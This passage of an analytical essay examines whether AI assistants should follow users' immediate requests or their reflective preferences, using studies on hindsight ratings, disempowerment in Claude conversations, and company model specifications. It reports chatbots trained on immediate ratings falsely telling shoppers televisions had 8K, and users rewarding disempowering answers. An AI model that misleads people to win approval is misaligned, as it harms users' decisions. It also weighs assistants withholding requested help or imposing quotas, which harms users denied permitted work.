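The analyst's case gives a rough idea of the difficulty. Even if her assistant knew that her β is 0.6 and that every report takes an effort of 5, her choice to hand them over would show only that *b* is below 8.3. By Sunday's standard, writing is worthwhile if *b* is above 5, so the assistant still couldn't tell whether she was making a mistake.

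Errors that people correct with experience may be easier to handle. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. It proves that some inference methods have guarantees in this situation and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The miscalibrated analyst might resemble this learner if she timed herself for a few weeks. The tempted analyst already knows what the report involves, so there is no reason to expect her choice on the hundredth Thursday to reveal more about her preferences than her choice on the first.

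### Asking people what they want

People are not always good at explaining their own choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people descriptions of two emails at a time and asked which one they would rather have an AI system draft. Participants tended to pick the email that took more effort to write, and urgency made almost no difference. Yet afterwards they ranked urgency as the most important reason. A rule based on what they said predicted 57.7% of their choices, compared with 61.3% for a rule based on what they had chosen.

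Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behaviour instead of surveys. But people ranked urgency and effort almost equally on average, at 2.06 and 2.18. The two rules were also similarly accurate, and always guessing the more common answer would have been right 55.2% of the time. Like Ellis and Huang, Lai and colleagues tested how well each source predicted choices, not whether people would endorse them. The analyst could be wrong about why she hands over her reports and still be right that she wants to write the next one.

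Some newer systems infer people's longer-term aims from what they do on their computers and then show them the inferences. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a participant whose system inferred that cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and assumed that this was a problem. He wondered whether his life was in disarray because he cooked too much, then decided that the tension was real but that nothing was wrong with it. Another participant found her results skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break, which gave it too little data to show that this was an unusual time for her.

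People may also change their behaviour because they know that a system is learning from it. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) warns that a profile built from such behaviour may describe the person someone aspires to be. The analyst might write every report herself for the two weeks in which a new assistant was learning her preferences. The assistant would then have learned the preference she holds on reflection, even though it had observed only what she did at work.

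### Ratings after the outcome

Companies also train assistants on how people rate the assistants' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People usually rate an answer before acting on it. The rating then depends on how well they expect things to go, and a misleading answer can raise those expectations.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a way around this, in which raters give their ratings after learning what happened. The study trained chatbots to advise shoppers who needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation of what the customer bought and whether it had the feature. The simulated outcome didn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot couldn't improve its ratings by raising false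 hopes. Another language model played the customer and gave the ratings during training.

As the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers became more satisfied but made worse purchases. In one case, the chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Liang and colleagues then tested both versions of the chatbot on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
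|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Participants couldn't tell the two chatbots apart until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can be misleading, but the researchers had told participants which feature they needed, so their choices could be right or wrong. Ratings made in hindsight are well suited to catching this kind of error. If the analyst rated her assistant on Friday, after two hours of checking its figures, her rating would reflect work she had forgotten to consider on Thursday.

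It is less clear how hindsight would help with temptation. The benefit of practice may take years to appear, so a simulation would need an assumption about how much the analyst will care about writing by then. She may also fail to notice what she has lost, as the Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did.

Collecting real verdicts later is possible but slow. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with an AI system and asks again when something related happens, such as a booking confirmation arriving after they asked for travel advice. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. When they changed their rating of how much they trusted an answer, they mostly lowered it. They said they did so because they had checked the answer or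 looked at their options again, not just because time had passed.

Eight people rated six qualities, so the result for trust (*p* = 0.045) could easily be chance. The extension also waits for an event such as a booking, but no email shows that the analyst's writing has got worse. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't claim that the later rating is the correct one.

### Approval and regret in real conversations

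In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team calls a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. By values they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences. This definition is close to Watson's account, and it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learning system needs.

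Under this definition, losing a skill is a harm only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on it. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. By the same standard, forgetting how to write reports would disempower the analyst if writing is how she works out what she thinks.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment. AI models rated this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

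| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant supports questionable beliefs | It confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | She leaves moral judgement to it systematically |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | She hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

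The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which applied to 0.076% of conversations. The other two kinds of severe rating were rarer, but each applied to more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe ratings of any kind were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and applied to less than 1% of those about software development. These figures are approximate. Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a conversation rated "severe" could be one that a human would rate "moderate". On the scale for actions, help with technical or low-stakes tasks also counts as harmless, so the analyst's requests would probably be rated harmless, however much she regretted them.

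The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average on all three scales. Training an assistant on these ratings might teach it to take over decisions that people would rather have kept. But Sharma and colleagues point out that the ratings could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Some of these users may be like the consultant, and a thumbs up doesn't show which ones. No one knows how the same users would have rated an answer that left more of the decision to them.

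The ratings did change when users could see the harm. The share of thumbs up was well below average when there were signs, often statements of regret, that people had acted against their values. It was above average when people had come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it.

Companies usually train assistants on scores from a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer, rather than directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model on 360 invented conversations, chosen because they were likely to draw out disempowering answers. Claude produced 32 answers for each conversation, and the researchers selected the one the preference model scored highest. This barely changed how common disempowering answers were. The preference model evidently didn't reward them as strongly as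 users' ratings would suggest, but training on its scores wouldn't remove them either. Another AI model judged which answers were disempowering, and adding a phrase like "but you know best" sometimes changed its classification of the same advice.

The clearest cases of regret came from about 50 conversations in which people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Some wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. They were disowning their choice to hand over the task, but many of the messages had also led to arguments or rejection, so some senders may have regretted the result more than the choice. People whose messages got a warm reply have little reason to come back and say they wish they had written them themselves.

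## Which verdict an assistant should act on

By the time people say they regret a message their assistant wrote, the assistant has already acted. When the analyst types her request on Thursday, the assistant could write the report, do what it guesses she would favour on reflection, ask her, or follow a setting she chose in advance. Each policy suits only some of the people who type that request.

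### Four ways to treat the same request

Doing as asked works well for the consultant, and for an analyst whose client has just moved the deadline to noon. Neither has to justify the request to the assistant, which doesn't need to know anything about them. The policy fails the analyst who is giving in to temptation. She gets a good draft within a minute every Thursday, and nothing reminds her that she wanted the practice.

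An assistant could do better by acting on what it infers she would prefer on reflection. Suppose she mentioned on Sunday that she wanted to improve, and her files contain two paragraphs from Thursday morning. The assistant might comment on those paragraphs and suggest an outline. But if it guesses wrong about the consultant, he gets a writing lesson instead of the report he asked for. Hiding the guess, for example by deliberately writing a thin draft so that he has to finish it, makes the mistake worse because he can't correct a guess he doesn't know about.

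Asking works best when the assistant has little evidence of what the user wants. "Do you want a draft, or help with your own?" takes a few seconds to answer, and the consultant and the analyst can answer it differently. But people who get the same question every week stop reading it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. The analyst's answer may also be unreliable, since temptation can change her judgement while it lasts.

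With a setting, she chooses on Sunday how much help the assistant will give. She might pick "hints only" for reports and "do it for me" for reference lists. This suits familiar weekly work, but it fails when Thursday doesn't go as she planned.

### How sure the assistant has to be

A small calculation shows how the choice depends on what the assistant knows. Let *p* be the chance that the user endorses handing over the task, given everything that has happened since Sunday. The assistant can comply, teach (give hints instead of a draft), or ask. A right guess scores +1, a wrong guess scores −1, and asking subtracts 0.2 for the interruption.

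Complying scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, and teaching scores 1 − 2*p*. If people answer reliably, asking always leads to the right action and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Complying beats asking only if *p* is above 0.9, and teaching beats asking only if *p* is below 0.1.

Now suppose that half of the tempted users say they endorse handing over the task. The assistant still correctly treats everyone who really endorses it. It is right for half of the tempted users and wrong for the other half, so their scores cancel out. Asking then scores *p* − 0.2.

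| Chance she endorses it (*p*) | Comply | Teach | Ask, reliable answers | Ask, half of the tempted say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.15 |

Complying immediately is better than asking when *p* is above 0.8, because asking then catches fewer mistakes for the same interruption. Teaching is better than asking when *p* is below 0.4, because most users in that range are tempted, and half of tempted users would choose a draft if asked. If four fifths of them chose a draft, asking would never do better than acting on the more likely guess.

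Yu and colleagues' figures for small tasks allow only a very rough estimate of *p*. If everyone who preferred AI also used it, people endorsed about 70% of the use (33% out of 47%). At that level, asking is better than complying in both versions of the calculation. But the true share is probably higher, and for a task as small as adding 27 and 56, asking first would take longer than adding them.

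The calculation also weights both kinds of mistake equally. If the consultant has an hour left, an unwanted lesson could lose him the client. If such a lesson scores −3 instead of −1, teaching beats asking only when *p* is below 0.24, even if half of the tempted users say yes. For reference lists, mistakenly drafting one instead of teaching does almost no harm, so the assistant should usually write them.

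### Answering on Sunday

A setting avoids the unreliable answer because the analyst chooses it before she is tempted. She also needs to choose it only once, so one question covers many reports.

On Thursday, the "hints only" setting does the same thing as an assistant that guesses she wants to learn, so it also scores 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is now the chance that she has a good reason to depart from her own plan. If her deadline moves one week in twenty, the setting scores 0.9 on average, which is better than even a reliable question on Thursday. If she has a good reason one week in four, it scores 0.5, and a reliable question is better.

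She could reduce these failures by deciding on Sunday which reasons will release her from her commitment. On Thursday, the assistant would then ask whether the client had moved the deadline, not whether she really wanted a draft. Temptation is less likely to change her memory of the client's phone call than her view of what is worth doing. The list of reasons has to be short, though, because Ainslie's warning about rules with exceptions also applies here.

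Another way to protect the plan is to delay changes to the setting until the next day, as in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment. That would stop her from switching it off at four o'clock because she is tired. It would also leave her without a draft when the deadline moves to noon, so a delay suits tasks that can wait.

ChatGPT's study mode is a weaker kind of setting. When OpenAI introduced it in July 2025, students could switch it on to get questions and hints instead of immediate answers, and switch it off mid-conversation. That is enough for a student who only needs a reminder of her plan, but a student who is tempted by immediate answers can turn it off with one click.

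The Turkish trial of GPT Tutor doesn't show how many people would leave such a mode on, because the researchers assigned the tutor to whole classes. The phone experiment is more encouraging because most people used the limits they were offered, although they had guidance.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

A problem close to the analyst's appears in *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave. Anthropic accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic makes an exception for people who have said they want to improve their abilities, and for cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest.

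Anthropic's guidance seems to favor acting on a user's considered preference, within limits. Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and it should ask if a request is truly ambiguous. It should also respect people's right to decide about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. Anthropic considers moralizing and paternalism disrespectful, and does not regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

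The consultant would therefore get his report without a lecture. An analyst who had told Claude on Sunday that she wanted to practise would probably get a reminder of that and an offer of help with her own draft. If she still asked for the report, she would probably get it. The hard case is the analyst who never mentioned her plan, because her requests look just like the consultant's.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) ranks instructions by who gives them, and a later instruction from the same person replaces an earlier one that contradicts it. If the analyst writes "don't draft my reports for me" on Sunday and "write it" in the same conversation on Thursday, the assistant should follow Thursday's instruction. It may push back politely if a request seems to go against her interests, but it should respect her final decision. This suits ordinary changes of mind, but it means she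 can't bind herself just by telling the assistant what she wants.

Someone else can hold her to a limit, because OpenAI gives developers who build products on its models more authority than the users of those products. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a tutor that gives hints, and a ninth-grade student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve a math problem. The tutor should keep guiding the student one step at a time. OpenAI also notes that one person can be both developer and user, so the analyst could build a small tool on Sunday that only gives hints. Under these rules, the tool should refuse if she asks it for a full answer on Thursday, though she could get around it by opening an ordinary chat window.

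OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update mainly concerned teenagers, false premises in users' requests, and clarity about what the models can do. The ranking of instructions has presumably stayed the same.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company's models follow this ranking instead of their own view of what benefits humanity. If they obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. That is a good reason for an assistant not to decide which ambitions people should have, but a weaker reason for it to ignore an ambition that the analyst has stated herself.

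Both companies admit that their models don't always follow these documents, so the documents are better evidence of the companies' aims than of the response the analyst would get on a given day.

### An assistant that argues back

A person who changes her mind may be giving in, or she may have learned something. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) considers AI advisers that help people live by their own values. An adviser can "drop anchor", keeping to the values its user started with, or "chase the horizon", adjusting to whatever she values now. The Anchoring Problem is Lang's name for the difficulty of deciding which values the adviser should follow.

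When Callard visited Hungary, an anchored adviser would have told her to stay vegetarian, although she had decided that being a good guest mattered more. An adviser that always adjusts would have accepted her decision, but it would also accept every excuse the analyst makes on a Thursday.

Lang's adviser would build one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become. It would draw on both interviews and records of what she does, because people can deceive themselves and records are easy to misread. It would then give the advice most likely to narrow the gap between the two models. However, her idea of the person she hopes to become may be vague, contradictory or too romantic. For example, an analyst might hope to write every report herself, lead a larger team and be home by five, but no advice could get her all three.

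For this reason, Lang wants the adviser to reason with the user about such conflicts. It would point out that she has handed over six reports since saying she wanted to write them herself, and ask whether she has changed her mind or is giving in to convenience. It would not accept a sudden change of values without a strong reason, but it would not decide for her either.

Such a conversation may be worthwhile despite the extra burden. Suppose it carries a penalty of 0.4 instead of 0.2, but only a tenth of tempted users still say that they endorse handing over the task. It then scores 0.4 + 0.2*p*, which is better than complying, teaching or asking the quick question when *p* is between about 0.27 and 0.75. These figures are invented, however. A clever adviser might also argue people out of good decisions, and a tired user may agree with anything to end the discussion.

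Holding the conversation on Sunday would avoid some of this. The analyst would have time to think, and the adviser could help her choose a setting. It would also be less intrusive than questioning her while she is trying to meet a deadline.

Lang imagines these advisers as products that people choose to buy. This removes one objection about paternalism, but a company that sells such an adviser has to compete with companies whose assistants simply agree. Given how users rated potentially disempowering conversations with Claude, an adviser trained on immediate ratings might gradually stop arguing.

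### Hints for everyone, and limits on use

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) want to change how assistants treat everyone, not just people who ask for practice. They worry about people losing skills and becoming addicted to AI, and think researchers have neglected both problems. They did a keyword search of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only ten about threats to thinking or mental health. Two of these were about addiction, and none were about losing skills.

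Chalkidis and Søgaard first propose an assistant that sometimes asks users to think. They tried this by telling an AI model, DeepSeek V3.2, to balance its users' requests against the need to protect their cognitive abilities. The model normally gave a long answer when asked about a recipe, but with this instruction it asked questions that might send the user to look in the fridge. Chalkidis and Søgaard tried only three such examples and say that researchers still have to test the effects on people.

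Experiments on learning give some support to this idea, since people who asked for hints or explanations often did better later than those who asked for answers. But a parent with two hungry children may only want dinner. An assistant that questions her treats her as if she wanted to learn to cook, although nothing in her request suggests it. Asking questions by default is easier to defend if she can turn it off by saying "just give me a recipe".

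The second proposal is to limit use. An assistant could suggest a break when it detects too much reliance, but Chalkidis and Søgaard expect people who are addicted to ignore the suggestion. They therefore favour quotas that stop the assistant from responding, especially for vulnerable users such as teenagers who use it heavily. They point out that companies already cap use on free plans for financial reasons.

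A time limit is badly suited to the analyst's problem. Handing a whole report to the assistant may take two minutes, while writing one with the help of hints may take two hours, so the limit would restrict someone who was still learning and hardly affect someone who had stopped learning. A limit on particular tasks would suit the problem better, but somebody would have to choose the tasks. The limit would be a commitment device if the analyst chose them herself, but one set by a regulator would also bind the consultant, who has nothing to gain from it.

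The case for imposed quotas is stronger when people have lost control of their AI use and keep trying and failing to cut back. Even Infante and colleagues allow for such cases. But much of the evidence Chalkidis and Søgaard cite comes from surveys taken at a single point in time, which can't show whether AI caused the problems or people with problems used AI more.

### Who would pay for a slower answer

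Chalkidis and Søgaard doubt that companies will adopt either measure without regulation, because both could reduce use. They report that Chinese authorities have announced interim rules on humanlike AI services that include time quotas and reminders, although the exact scope is unclear.

OpenAI doesn't allow its models to pursue revenue as a goal, and in one example the assistant tells a user with little money that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI also says it intends to train models for users' benefit, not for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them. These commitments rule out obvious abuses, but they don't settle whether a quick draft or an hour of practice benefits the analyst more.

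OpenAI's product changes have not all favoured the same verdict. In January 2026, the company shortened the default time that one of its models spent thinking, after observing that users preferred faster responses. That decision followed what people choose in the moment, although users could still pick a longer setting. In March, according to OpenAI's notes, it reduced teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe". This partly addressed a complaint by Chalkidis and Søgaard, who had suspected that the offers of further help at the end of many answers were there to prolong conversations.

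The bigger commercial risk of giving the analyst a hint at four o'clock is that she will take her request to a competitor. A company that only wanted to keep people on its site might prefer to teach, since a lesson takes longer than a draft. Settings reduce the risk of losing her because she has asked for the hints, and a company could even sell the settings as a feature. Offering hints that nobody requested would require either unusually patient customers or a rule that applied to every company.

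### When the assistant changes what she wants

All four policies assume that the analyst has a verdict for the assistant to find or follow. Over several years, the assistant may also change her verdict. *Constructive Alignment* describes a mathematical model by Carroll and colleagues (2024) that includes this possibility. Most models treat a person's reward function as fixed, but in this one the assistant's actions can change it.

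They use the model to show that common training methods favour different moments in a person's life. Learning from demonstrations favours the preferences she had early on. Training on ratings favours those she has after using the system. Recommendation systems built for engagement favour what holds her attention now. For the newcomer who came to like having AI write her letters, a system that had learned from her first month would let her write them herself, while one that had learned from her ratings five years later would write them for her. An engineer who chooses a training method therefore partly chooses which of a user's verdicts counts, perhaps without noticing.

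One cautious answer is to accept only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person might have. Suppose writing the newcomer's letters scores −1 by her early tastes and +2 by her later ones, compared with doing nothing, while coaching her scores +1 and −1. Both policies fail because each scores below zero by one set of tastes. Correcting her spelling passes if it scores +1 by both.

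This test works much like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, except that it gives a veto to each set of tastes instead of each day. It has a similar weakness because doing nothing always passes, so a system that followed the test would often do nothing. But doing nothing on Thursday isn't neutral, because it leaves the analyst to write the report, as she had planned on Sunday.

*Constructive Alignment* instead accepts that assistants will influence people and tries to limit how much. It compares what a person would come to want with the assistant and what she would come to want under some baseline, such as very little intervention. If Δ is the gap between the two at time *t*, the limits are

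$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

*B* caps the total gap over the whole period, and δ caps the gap at any one time. Suppose the analyst's wish to write her own reports would stay at 7 out of 10 without the assistant, but would fall to 6.5, 5.5 and 4 over three months with it. The gaps are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, which add up to 5. With *B* at 6 and δ at 2, the total is acceptable, but the gap in the third month is too large.

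The result depends on the baseline. With a good human mentor, her wish might have risen to 8.5 by the third month. If the mentor is the baseline, an assistant that left her at 7 would also have influenced her, by failing to encourage her. *Constructive Alignment* suggests a human tutor as the baseline for education, and concedes that a baseline of no intervention works badly when existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. It leaves open the choice of baseline and the size of both limits. A company could choose them to suit its product, and neither she nor the company can observe the life she would have led without the product.

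Two other requirements would be easier to apply. One is that the assistant should not make people's factual errors worse. It could go further and tell the analyst how long people usually spend checking its drafts. That would help her if she is miscalibrated and leave the decision to her.

The other is that an assistant should keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. With her agreement, it might leave every fourth report to her. By spring she would still know how to write one, and she could judge from recent experience whether she wanted to write more.
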